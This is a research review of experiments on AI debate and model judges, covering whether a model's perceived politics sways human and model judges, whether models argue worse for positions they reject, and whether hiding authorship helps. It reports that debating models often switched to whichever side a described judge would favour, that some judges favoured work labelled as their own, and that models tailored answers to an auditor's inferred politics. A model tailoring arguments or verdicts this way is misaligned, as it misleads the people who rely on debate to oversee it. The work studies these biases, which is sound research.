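Several hundred people have judged debates between two copies of the same language model, but no experiment published by early October 2026 appears to have changed what they believed about the model's politics. These debates still show whether people learn anything from a model that argues against itself, and some test whether a model argues less well for a side it wouldn't choose.

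### The missing experiment

To test directly whether a model's perceived politics affects how judges weigh its arguments, researchers would tell some judges that the debating model leans left and others that it leans right. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest by using warnings about ChatGPT, but their participants heard only one side of each question.

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports an experiment in which language-model agents with explicit Republican, Democratic or neutral personas argued with one another. The researchers measured how each agent's own attitude shifted during the debate, but not whether a judge weighed an argument differently because a Republican agent had made it.

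The experiments with human judges did not vary the debating model's reputation between conditions, so comparing the conditions can't show whether that reputation affected the verdicts.

### GPT-4o on both sides of COVID-19 claims

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues came closest to party politics among those with human judges. They surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half had mainstream beliefs, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks don't work. Each judge said whether a claim was true, read GPT-4o's arguments about it over three rounds, and then answered again. A source's reputation should matter most when people can't check its claims, and these judges often couldn't because they had no access to the articles that GPT-4o cited.

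The table shows how often their answers were correct.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. If sceptical judges had dismissed GPT-4o as speaking for the other political side, they would have ignored both debaters and kept their original views. The result therefore counts against the idea that judges disregard almost everything a model argues because of its perceived politics, at least among judges who had received no warning about the model.

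In the consultancies, judges seem to have trusted GPT-4o too much. The published breakdown implies that they ended up agreeing with it in about 60% of the 223 sessions in which it argued against their first answer. In 140 of those sessions, the judge had started with the right answer and GPT-4o was defending the wrong one, and judges gave up the right answer in about half of them.

Sceptical judges may have been a little more wary. When the adviser argued against their first answer, they switched to its answer in about 52% of sessions, compared with 66% for mainstream judges. This difference disappeared in debates, where sceptical judges changed their answer in 28% of sessions and mainstream judges in 24%. A mild discount on all AI arguments could produce this pattern, because distrust would weaken a lone adviser's influence more than that of two opposing debaters. But each group contained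 only 34 people, who each judged several claims, so the difference could easily be chance.

A one-sided discount would be much harder to see in these figures. A sceptic who always dismissed whichever argument sounded like official health advice would misjudge claims when the official view was right and judge them correctly when it was wrong, and the two effects would partly cancel in an accuracy score. Many of the claims also have no obvious political side, such as the claim that men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus.

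The way judges were selected also weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Such people are probably the least likely to judge an argument by its source. A developer might well choose its judges the same way, but the result is weaker evidence of how the public would react.

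The researchers also gave the debater defending the truth a pool of factual sources and its opponent a pool of misinformation, which was harder to find. If one case looked less well supported, the evidence available to it is a likelier reason than GPT-4o's politics. A judge who saw only the transcript could not tell which explanation was right.

### What the political controls can and can't show

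Rahman and colleagues recorded whether each judge was conservative, liberal or moderate, but their data are less useful for this question than that suggests. They fitted regressions to predict whether a judge would answer correctly. For consultancies, they controlled for political stance and experience with language models. For debates, they replaced political stance with whether the judge lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, partly based on a stepwise procedure, which keeps or drops variables according to how much they improve the prediction.

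The reported results compare judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. In consultancies, the odds of a correct answer were 0.70 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10). In debates, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, and so does the interval for the change between the two procedures. The analysis included political stance only as a control, and the paper gives no coefficient for it.

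The absence of politics from the debate regression is only weak evidence that politics did little to predict who would judge a debate correctly, because a stepwise procedure can easily drop a real influence when there are only 51 judges. The regressions also predict accuracy, not which side a judge chose. A conservative who discounted every argument for mask-wearing and a liberal who discounted every argument against it could be equally accurate.

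The judges' own politics also can't be used to infer what they thought of the model. Rahman and colleagues describe surveying judges' social and political beliefs, having them rate their own experience with AI tools, and having them explain each final verdict in writing, but they describe no question about which way GPT-4o leans. A conservative who regards GPT-4o as a liberal product would therefore count as the same kind of judge as one who has never thought about its politics.

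A second part of the study hints indirectly at how much a judge's background mattered. The researchers asked GPT-4o to play the judge, with or without a profile of the real person that included political stance and beliefs about COVID-19. For consultancies, the profile raised agreement with the person's actual verdict from 52.2% to 64.7%. For debates, it made little difference (67.9% without, 66.1% with). Perhaps people's backgrounds matter less once they have heard both sides. But GPT-4o may also be poor at imitating a person's reaction to GPT-4o, and the imitation could leave out suspicion about the model's politics.

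### When the judge knows which side the model favours

Recchia and colleagues would prefer judges not to know the model's own answer, because knowing it invites confirmation bias. They add that judges may assume a model is highly competent because they are being paid to evaluate it. A judge who makes that assumption and knows the model's answer has a reason to favour the debater defending that answer before reading either argument.

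Their Study 1 measured the pull of a reputation for being right. It involved 192 people, who each answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. There were two possible answers to each question. The researchers told people that the model was correct most of the time, and in fact its own answer was right on three of each person's four questions. (The paper names GPT-4 in introducing the experiment and GPT-3.5 in describing the method. Both are long out of date.)

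Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely and could ask which answer it preferred. Participants who had not read the two arguments moved towards the model's answer by 1.60 in log-odds, the scale of the weighting formula used earlier, compared with 1.07 for those who had. Someone who began undecided would therefore end up 83% confident in the model's answer without the arguments and 74% confident with them.

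A person who knew only that the model was right three times in four should be 75% confident in its answer. The group that read both arguments moved about as much as that would justify, and the other group moved more. This is only a rough comparison, because nobody told participants the exact figure and they had a whole conversation to go on. Still, reading the model's argument against its own answer seems to have made people less deferential.

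Reading the model's two arguments had no significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. People who had read the arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Their confidence ratings were slightly less well calibrated, since deferring to a model that is usually right is a fairly good strategy.

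A model's record on contract law gives a judge some reason to care which answer it favours. On rent control, no comparable record exists for whether tenants' security should outweigh the supply of new flats, so knowing which side the model favours would give a judge little evidence about the question but might still sway them.

Study 1 can't show what would happen if judges didn't know the model's side, because every judge could learn it by pressing a button. The two arguments also contained no rebuttals. The difference between 1.60 and 1.07 measures the effect of adding a short debate to what judges already knew about the model. Some of that effect may come from having two arguments to think about, regardless of who wrote them.

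### Does a model argue worse for the side it disbelieves?

Recchia and colleagues mention in a footnote that a model may or may not argue effectively for an answer it considers wrong, particularly if its training has rewarded truthful answers. This is the most defensible version of the suspicion that a model will strawman the side it disagrees with. If it is correct, a judge who gives that side less weight is reacting to a real weakness, although the judge could find that weakness by reading the argument.

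In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested the idea on the 145 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, on which they had already established each model's stance. The debaters were GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each debate was between two different models, and across the debates every model defended both sides of every question. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

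The measure of persuasiveness was an Elo rating, which estimates a competitor's skill from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. Each model received one rating for debates in which it defended its own stance and another for debates in which it argued against that stance. All four models had a higher rating when they defended their own stance. They also persuaded the judge more often with their own stance in consultancies, where no opponent could exploit a weak argument.

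The researchers measured argument quality without using debate verdicts. For each question, they took three arguments a model had made for its own stance and three it had made against it. They paired them and asked GPT-5-chat which of each pair was clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, and which did more to attack the other side. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which model had written the arguments or what that model's stance was. For all four models, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own stance as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples, and to attack the other side more.

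The models won more often with arguments that another model considered worse. Carro and colleagues suggest comparing this to human lying. Liars have to work harder and often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which people can mistake for quality. They doubt how far the comparison applies to AI systems.

A simpler explanation is that the two measures used different judges, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku already favored certain answers. Haiku judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and in different orders, and on average it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs substantially influenced its decisions. If the debating models usually shared those beliefs, they would win more often when arguing their own stance because the judge agreed with it.

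Suppose all four debaters and the judge think that a person should obey the law rather than keep a promise, and the judge votes for obeying the law 80% of the time, whatever anyone writes. Every debater then wins 80% of its debates when it defends its own stance and 20% when it argues against it. The ratings would show a large gap even if the models tried equally hard on both sides and wrote equally well. Having each model argue both sides doesn't remove this problem, because the popular side stays popular whoever defends it. (The four models did consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise.)

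The same explanation would also account for the quality ratings. A debater on the unpopular side has more to overcome, so it may present more evidence and attack more, write an argument that looks better, and still lose. To separate the effect of a debater's commitment from that of a side's popularity, researchers would have to study questions on which the debaters disagree with one another.

The higher ratings for a model's own stance only weakly support the suspicion that a model strawmans the side it disagrees with, and the blind comparison is evidence against it. Both experiments used model judges, and neither gave the debaters a known political reputation. A human judge who knows of Claude's reputation for leaning left might respond differently to the same arguments.

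The experiments also give a reason to doubt that a model's choice of side reveals its sincere view. In some debates, a model read a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with its stance, then chose which side to defend. All four models often switched to the side the described judge would favor, but they rarely abandoned their own stance without such a description. Only the debaters saw the description, and the actual judge was instructed to stay objective. A model that argues for a rent cap may therefore have chosen that side because it expects the judge to favor it.

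### Instructions that leave room to concede

Experiments with looser instructions support the suspicion more strongly. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied 616 people in Britain, about 450 of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. GPT-4o was instructed to maintain that it has gone too far in some conversations and not far enough in others, and had no assigned position in the rest. The remaining participants recorded their own views without talking to a model.

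Opinions moved towards whichever position GPT-4o was assigned, but they moved further when it argued that feminism has not gone far enough. They also moved in that direction when it had no assigned position, so this seems to be its own lean. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that a model's lean affects how effectively it can express different positions.

These listeners were human, which makes the result more relevant than ratings from a model judge. The result could still have other causes, since the case for going further may be easier to make, or British people may be more open to it. GPT-4o had instructions to hold its position if it was tenable but none about persuading anyone, so it was free to concede. But Rahman and colleagues told their advisers not to concede and to put winning above absolute honesty.

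The conservative side had the larger effect in the experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues. Different models argued the two sides, so this doesn't refute the result on feminism, but it makes it risky to assume that a left-leaning model will always be less persuasive when it argues for the right.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had models write short cases for both sides of about 900 questions on which people disagree, including whether legal protection for immigrants who arrived as children is good for America. The researchers added another copy of the model as a critic, to make sure that the model defended its assigned position in each case without conceding to the other side, because models are harder to steer on some topics than on others.

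One check suggests that the written arguments matter. When the judges, which were copies of the same model, saw only a bare "yes" and "no", they gave both very low scores and stayed neutral. They were much more likely to take a side after reading written arguments. One argument may have been better than the other, or reading about the subject may have brought out the judge's own lean. The second explanation has some support, because judges in full debates tended to keep their initial stance whichever models were debating.

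*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* reports that agents with a Republican persona drifted towards the neutral position as the debate went on, while agents with a Democratic persona largely kept theirs. This comes close to strawmanning the Republican side. A judge would have grounds to think that the Republican agent didn't believe what it was arguing, much as the students in the Castro experiments did when a debater made concessions. The agents were playing characters, though, and weren't competing for a verdict.

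The evidence suggests that a judge should worry more about a strawman when the model had loose instructions to represent a view than when it had strict instructions to win. Even then, the judge would have to find the weakness in the text rather than assume it from the model's reputation.

### What judges believed before the debate

In an experiment published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues studied how judges' existing beliefs affect their verdicts when Claude Opus 4.5 argues both sides. The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the judges in each condition started with a false general belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to choose the wrong statement about American policy towards them in the 1970s.

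The study included 507 people. Among those who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancies it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, corrects people's beliefs.

The human result is less impressive than it sounds, because people in the debate condition began well below 50%, and answering at random the second time would have improved their score by almost nine points. Judging from the percentages, about 90 people were in this condition, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way and isn't clearly better than guessing. Two other groups answered the question again after a debate, before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Neither increase was significant on its own,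 but all three groups improved.

The judges were evidently willing to learn from a model that argued both sides. But the topics had no obvious left or right side, so even a judge who thought Claude was partisan had little reason to discount its arguments. The experiment is best read as a baseline for debates in which the debater's politics don't come up.

Highly confident answers were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, 61% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of answers given with at least 85% confidence. Only about a quarter of answers were that confident. On rent control, nobody could check whether confident answers were more often correct, and a judge who is confident because they assume the other side is a strawman would look the same as one who is confident for good reasons.

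The researchers also gave model judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's reaction resembled motivated reasoning.

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Both kinds of judge moved away from their initial belief after a consultancy, presumably because the adviser argued against that belief half the time. After a debate, they moved slightly further towards it. They had heard good arguments on both sides but seem to have given more weight to the one that supported their belief. In the weighting formula, this is a discount applied only to the argument against the judge's belief.

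Results differed for other model judges. When given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% correct before a debate to 20.2% afterwards, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The judges also received their beliefs as instructions, so a judge that kept its belief may only have been following instructions. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a person would resist changing a belief held for years.

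These experiments show that a one-sided pattern can arise when nobody has mentioned the debater's politics. A landlord who became more opposed to a rent cap after a left-leaning model's debate might have reacted the same way to a model they knew nothing about.

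## Tests of model judges that are told who wrote an argument

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so the judge is often another language model. It learned from text in which people praise, mock and stereotype politicians, newspapers and AI companies. Although the model has no party loyalty, those associations could affect its verdict if its instructions identify an argument's author. Researchers have tested this with nationalities, party labels and the names of models.

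### Reputations learned from text

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for party politics inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. She trained simple classifiers on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text from the US Congress. One direction in those numbers would correctly rank a pair of texts, one Republican and one Democratic, by party about 94.5% of the time. Pushing the numbers along that direction also changed what the model wrote.

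Models can exaggerate political parties' positions. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) reports that models asked to place the parties on a seven-point scale gave more polarised answers than people did. A model judge that exaggerates in this way may treat an argument as out of character for its author when a person would not.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) had models that process both images and text assess the credibility of news articles, and varied the outlet's name and how well the article was sourced. The outlet's reputation could outweigh the evidence in the article, although models gave the evidence more weight when instructed to.

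A debating model's reputation may be harder for a judge to learn. The judge's training text ends before the judge is released, so it may contain a lot about ChatGPT or Grok but nothing about the version that is debating. Any discount would then be based on the reputation of an older model.

### The same statements under ten attributions

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral. Their preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, gives the detailed results. Each model first wrote 50 short statements of its own position on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine, for a total of 4,800 statements.

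All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 100% (the original scale ran from 0 to 1) and briefly explained each rating. They did this ten times, with only the stated author changing:

- no author
- "a person"
- a person from the US, France or China (three attributions)
- an unnamed language model
- one of the four models, with its name and country (four attributions)

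This produced 192,000 ratings. With the author hidden, every model's average agreement with every other model's statements was above 90%, and usually close to 95%. Taiwan's sovereignty was the main exception, with DeepSeek agreeing only 56% on average with Grok 2's statements. Germani and Spitale take the general agreement as evidence that the models don't hold the clashing ideologies that the press attributes to them. The high agreement also limits the experiment, which could easily detect a label that lowered ratings but would often miss one that raised them, because a rating already at 95% has little room to rise.

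When the prompt attributed the statements to a person from China, agreement fell in all four models. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the largest drop, 6.2 percentage points below its ratings with the author hidden. On international politics the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. (Mistral's 4.5 points were not statistically significant.)

The penalty for Chinese authorship seems to depend on how the statement fits the author. Germani and Spitale found no visible drop in ratings on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to a Chinese person. A general distrust of Chinese authors should have lowered ratings on every subject.

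### A Chinese author who supports Taiwan's independence

One of Grok 2's statements called for the world to recognise Taiwan as a sovereign state, citing democracy and self-determination. When the prompt attributed it to "a person", DeepSeek gave it 85%. DeepSeek treated the argument as coherent but noted that it overlooked complexities of the One-China policy, under which Taiwan is part of China. When the prompt attributed the same words to "a person from China", DeepSeek gave them 0%, stressing that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

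Germani and Spitale give three similar examples.

| Judge | Statement | Stated author | Agreement | Agreement when the author was "a person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Taiwan is a sovereign state | A person from China | 0% | 85% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | Russia is to blame in Ukraine | A person from China | 15% | 95% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | The media should be independent | A person from China | 20% | 95% |
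| Grok 2 | Healthcare should be universal and publicly funded | A person from the USA | 0% | 95% |

DeepSeek treated the mismatch between author and opinion as a fault in the statement. Against-lean credit would have the opposite effect, making a Chinese speaker who supports Taiwan's independence more credible than an anonymous one.

A model judge that did the same in the rent control debate would mark down a left-leaning model's case against the cap because the argument was out of character for that model. The verdict would move towards the cap, as it would if the judge suspected a strawman, even though the judge had found no weakness in the argument.

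Germani and Spitale suggest that models rate a statement from its author's presumed perspective. They asked for agreement without setting a standard for a good argument, so DeepSeek's 0% may in effect be an estimate of whether a typical Chinese citizen would agree, rather than an opinion of the argument. Germani and Spitale also consider whether companies trained the models to echo official positions on sensitive subjects. That might explain DeepSeek's caution about Taiwan, but it less naturally explains why Grok 2 rejected public healthcare when an American proposed it.

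One rating of one statement is weak evidence. Germani and Spitale chose the example to illustrate an effect, and DeepSeek might have given a different number on a second attempt. A drop of 85 points is also far from typical. DeepSeek's overall average fell by roughly six points, about as much as it would have if its rating had dropped by 85 points on seven statements in every hundred and stayed the same on the rest.

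The example also has no counterpart in which a Chinese author defends the One-China principle, so it can't show whether the label hurts only unexpected opinions or anything a Chinese author writes about Taiwan. The models argued for their own positions, and even DeepSeek's statements often departed from Chinese policy, so the experiment contained few statements on Taiwan that a model would predict from a Chinese author.

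### When the named author is a model

Attributing a statement to a named model is the closest match to giving a debater a reputation, and most of the effects were small. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when the prompt named them as its author than when it named no author, while o3-mini agreed slightly more. Attributing statements to an unnamed language model lowered agreement by less than one point in the same three models and raised it by 0.6 points in o3-mini.

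Differences were larger on some topics. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement averaged 98.3% when the prompt named it as the author and about 94.5% to 94.8% when the prompt named one of the other models. Grok 2 agreed less with statements about international politics when the prompt credited them to DeepSeek.

The most striking case again concerned Taiwan. With the author hidden, DeepSeek gave 50% to a statement by Grok 2 in favour of independence. It gave 0% to a very similar statement when the prompt named DeepSeek itself as the author, and in its reasoning it weighed the quality of the argument against the Chinese government's position. The developer's political reputation seems to have changed the judgement, but the label described DeepSeek as a language model from China, so the country may have had the effect rather than the name. The two statements were also not identical.

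Other researchers have found much larger effects from models' names in judgments of texts unrelated to politics. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose between texts labeled with the true model's name, a false one or none. Claude's texts scored 60% under Claude's name and 18% under Gemini's. But the researchers changed all the names at once, so Claude's texts were also competing against another model's texts labeled as Claude's.

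Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, point out that tests that use real names can't separate a model's preference for itself from its response to another model's reputation, so they left names out. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of 20 story ingredients. Models had picked the ingredients from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal who had picked them. The prompt described each set, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

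The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges favoured sets labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for those sets, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled "other". When the models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

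*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that naming the authors made almost no difference when eight models ranked answers to medical questions. The judges favoured their own answers by an average of 1.24 on the researchers' measure when names were hidden, and by 0.09 less when names were shown. The reduction was statistically significant only for Claude Opus 5. The judges may already have been favouring answers written in their own model's style, in which case showing the names would change little. The story ingredients had no style, so judges could go only by the label.

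If two copies of one model debate, a preference for that model's name or style would benefit both sides and largely cancel out. A name could still tilt the verdict if the judge associates it with one side of the question, as DeepSeek seems to have done with Taiwan. The experiments with story ingredients and medical answers couldn't test that, because neither task was political.

### Party labels

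*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) uses language models to repeat an earlier experiment in which human coders judged political statements labelled with the name of an Austrian party or with no name. The models judged statements to be more positive when the label named the Greens or the centre-left party, and more negative when it named the centre-right or far-right party. The human coders had reacted only to the two parties at the extremes. But the models were classifying what a statement expressed, and a party's name can be a reasonable clue to the meaning of an ambiguous sentence while being a much worse clue to whether an argument is sound.

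*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) comes closer to testing judgements of credibility. Models decided whether claims in social media posts were true or false. For 552 politically neutral claims, the poster's profile included "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or no mention of a party. The researchers compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

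Post-training made Llama 3.1 70B and Tülu 3 70B more doubtful of Republicans relative to Democrats, and made OLMo 2 32B less doubtful. For probabilities near 50%, the shifts were about 0.8, 2.6 and 1.0 percentage points, respectively. In the same project, post-training changed models' reactions to an emoji of the poster's favourite colour by up to about 1.2 points, so two of the three party shifts were no larger than the shift from an irrelevant detail.

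These small effects don't rule out a larger one in debates about policy. AlDahoul and Zaki used neutral claims to separate the effect of the party label from that of the content, but a neutral claim can't go against its author's politics. Their experiment could detect a general distrust of one party but not a reaction like DeepSeek's to the Taiwan statement. They also cite observational evidence that AI assistants rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. Republicans and Democrats post different things, so this evidence can't isolate the label's effect.

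A party label can have a far larger effect when it describes the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide the parties. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the range fell to 14 to 43%. The models were giving opinions, not judging arguments, but anyone testing a model judge with party labels should make sure the prompt doesn't also hint at the tester's politics.

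### From a rating to a verdict

In a University of Zurich press release on the *Science Advances* paper, Spitale described language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". Ratings of single statements can't fully support that claim for debate. A judge can disagree with the side that argued better, and a rating of agreement doesn't show how well the judge thought a position was argued.

The verdict also depends on whether the judge discounts both arguments or only one. Suppose a model judge that doesn't know the author would give 70 points to the case for the cap and 80 to the case against. If naming the author lowers both scores by six points, the case against still wins, 74 to 64. If it lowers only the unexpected argument's score, here the case against, by 24 points, the case for the cap wins, 70 to 56. Both penalties match averages that Germani and Spitale measured for DeepSeek,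 but their models never compared two opposing arguments from one author, so their ratings don't show which pattern would occur in a debate.

A change in a judge's ratings may not change its decisions. As a check on their method, AlDahoul and Zaki told seven commercial models that a poster had already made two false claims. All seven models' responses shifted toward doubt on the finer-grained measures. But when the models could answer only "true" or "false", the answers from Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed. A debater's vague political reputation may affect a judge's decision even less than a record of false claims, at least when one argument is clearly better.

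*The Silent Judge* (2025) tested choices between two texts, which are closer to a debate verdict. When GPT-4o chose between two stories, it picked the first 78% of the time if the labels said a human wrote the first and a language model wrote the second. When the researchers swapped the labels, that fell to 62%. With two ordinary responses, the same swap lowered the rate only from 45% to 41%. Labels can therefore change some choices between texts, but the two texts in this test had different labels, while the arguments in a debate between two copies of a model would have the same one.

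A label's effect probably also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. On a five-point scale, people rated the faulty comments 3.35 when they were attributed to a human, 2.53 when attributed to AI and 2.40 when unlabelled. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't differ significantly between any two labels. The topics were deliberately neutral, but the result suggests that a model judge told to assess reasoning may be less affected by a label than one asked whether it agrees.

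In the experiments with nationalities and parties, the prompt also presented each statement as the author's own view. DeepSeek might have rated the Taiwan statement differently if the prompt had explained that a debating coach told the Chinese author which side to take. It is unknown whether current models take such an assignment into account, and they may differ, as model judges did when Carro and colleagues gave them the same false belief.

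## What hiding the debater's identity could achieve, and how to measure it

If a model's reputation affects how judges weigh its arguments, an obvious remedy is to hide the model's identity from them. Researchers have tried blinding with people reading the news and with scientists reviewing each other's papers. It often reduced the effect of reputation, but it couldn't remove clues in the text itself.

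### What there is to hide

A developer running the rent control debate could keep several things from the judge:

- **The model's name.** Without it, a judge can't easily draw on memories of how ChatGPT or Grok usually answers.
- **The developer.** A judge who knows only that an OpenAI model wrote the arguments can still think of the company's politics, so hiding the model's name alone achieves little.
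- **The fact that one model wrote both sides.** A judge who thinks two rival models are debating has less reason to expect either of them to produce a strawman.
- **The style.** Word choice, layout and favourite phrases may give the model away to a reader who knows it well.

Hiding that both debaters are copies of one model has a drawback that the other kinds of concealment don't. A judge who takes the copies for independent opponents may read too much into the absence of a point that both missed.

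### News readers who couldn't see the outlet's name

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *An Online Experimental Platform to Assess Trust in the Media* (2018) describes an experiment in which 3,432 Americans rated their trust in articles from seven news outlets on a scale from 1 to 5. The website randomly showed some readers the outlet's name and hid it from others. Showing the name lowered average trust only slightly, from 3.22 to 3.08 among readers who saw no photographs, but the changes within each party were much larger.

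| Outlet | Democrats, name hidden | Democrats, name shown | Republicans, name hidden | Republicans, name shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 3.26 | 2.10 | 3.31 | 3.95 |
| The New York Times | 3.86 | 4.30 | 2.86 | 2.16 |
| Associated Press | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.02 | 2.58 |

Democrats and Republicans trusted Fox News articles almost equally when the name was hidden, but their trust differed by 1.85 points when it was shown. Because the two parties reacted in opposite directions, average trust among all readers fell by only 0.31 points. A debate experiment that reported only the average verdict could miss a large effect in the same way.

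Hiding the name narrowed the partisan gap in trust less for The New York Times. Republicans still trusted its articles a full point less than Democrats did, presumably because of something in the articles. But readers chose what to read, so the two parties may have rated different stories.

Gallup and the Knight Foundation repeated the experiment during the 2020 presidential campaign with 1,550 users and 11 outlets, this time also replacing any mention of the outlet inside an article. *NewsLens 2020* (2021) reports that party supporters rated friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher than hostile ones when they could see the names and 0.51 stars higher when they couldn't, so hiding the names removed about 63% of the gap. Nearly all of the change came from hostile outlets, whose articles averaged 2.83 stars with the name and 3.63 without it.

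This is the most encouraging evidence for blinding, but the 63% doesn't apply to debate verdicts. A reader who distrusts Fox News marks down a Fox article, but a debate judge who distrusts a model might mark down its arguments on both sides, which would rarely change the winner. The news outlets also had long-established reputations, whereas most people seem to have only weak opinions about the politics of language models.

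A source's name also matters less for some tasks than for others. In *Fair and Balanced?* (Budak, Goel and Rao, 2016), 749 people rated how positive or negative 10,502 political articles were towards each party. One person rated each article with the outlet's name shown, and another rated it with the name hidden. The two groups' ratings were similar, with 81% agreement.

These raters had passed a test of political knowledge, and they had to describe what an article did, while the Gallup readers had to say whether they trusted it. A person may describe an article fairly and still distrust it because of the outlet's name. If so, asking debate judges narrow questions, such as whether each side answered the other's best objection, could reduce the effect of a model's reputation even when judges know which model is debating.

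Blind ratings also show how much slant survives without a name. AllSides, a company that rates media bias, asks people across the political spectrum to rate headlines and stories with the branding removed. On its scale from −9 (left) to +9 (right), AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025) gives the television channel MS NOW a score of −5.08 and The Daily Wire a score of 3.5. But in AllSides' *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey* (2023), articles from CNN scored −0.67, which counts as centre, at a time when AllSides had rated CNN as left. (After further reviews, the company moved it to "lean left".)

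Blinding would help most with a model like CNN in that survey, whose reputation was more partisan than its text.

### Reviewers who guess the author

Many scientific conferences use double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote the papers they assess. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment at a 2017 web search conference that supports this practice. Reviewers who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors (by a factor of 1.76) and papers from top institutions (by a factor of 1.67).

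Researchers tested how well blinding works by asking reviewers at three computer science conferences in 2016 to name an author if they thought they could. Between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who guessed were right 72% to 85% of the time. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were not reliably more accurate.

Reviewers at one conference said that when they guessed who wrote a paper, they relied mainly on its topic or on references to the authors' earlier work. A judge reading an argument about rent control has neither clue. But there are only a handful of famous chatbots, compared with thousands of computer scientists, so a judge who picks one of five at random will be right 20% of the time.

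Wrong guesses matter too. Several reviewers admitted to the conference organisers that they had been sure of an author's identity and had been wrong. A judge who mistakes Gemini's argument for ChatGPT's will judge it by ChatGPT's reputation. If judges' guesses vary, the effects may partly cancel in the average verdict, but individual verdicts could still be skewed.

Models are better than people at this kind of guessing. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026), twenty graduate researchers and the model Qwen2.5-72B tried to pick a paper's author from five candidates using only the title and abstract. The researchers were right 11% of the time and the model 42%. The researchers' score is below the 20% expected from chance, perhaps because the wrong candidates looked unusually plausible, and it rests on only 100 judgements.

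The model apparently relied heavily on matching the paper's subject to each candidate's research. Its shortlist of about two names included the author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, and 52% to 62% of the time when they worked on similar problems. Two debaters always write about the same question, so a judge trying to identify them would have to rely on how the arguments are written.

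### Recognising a model by its prose

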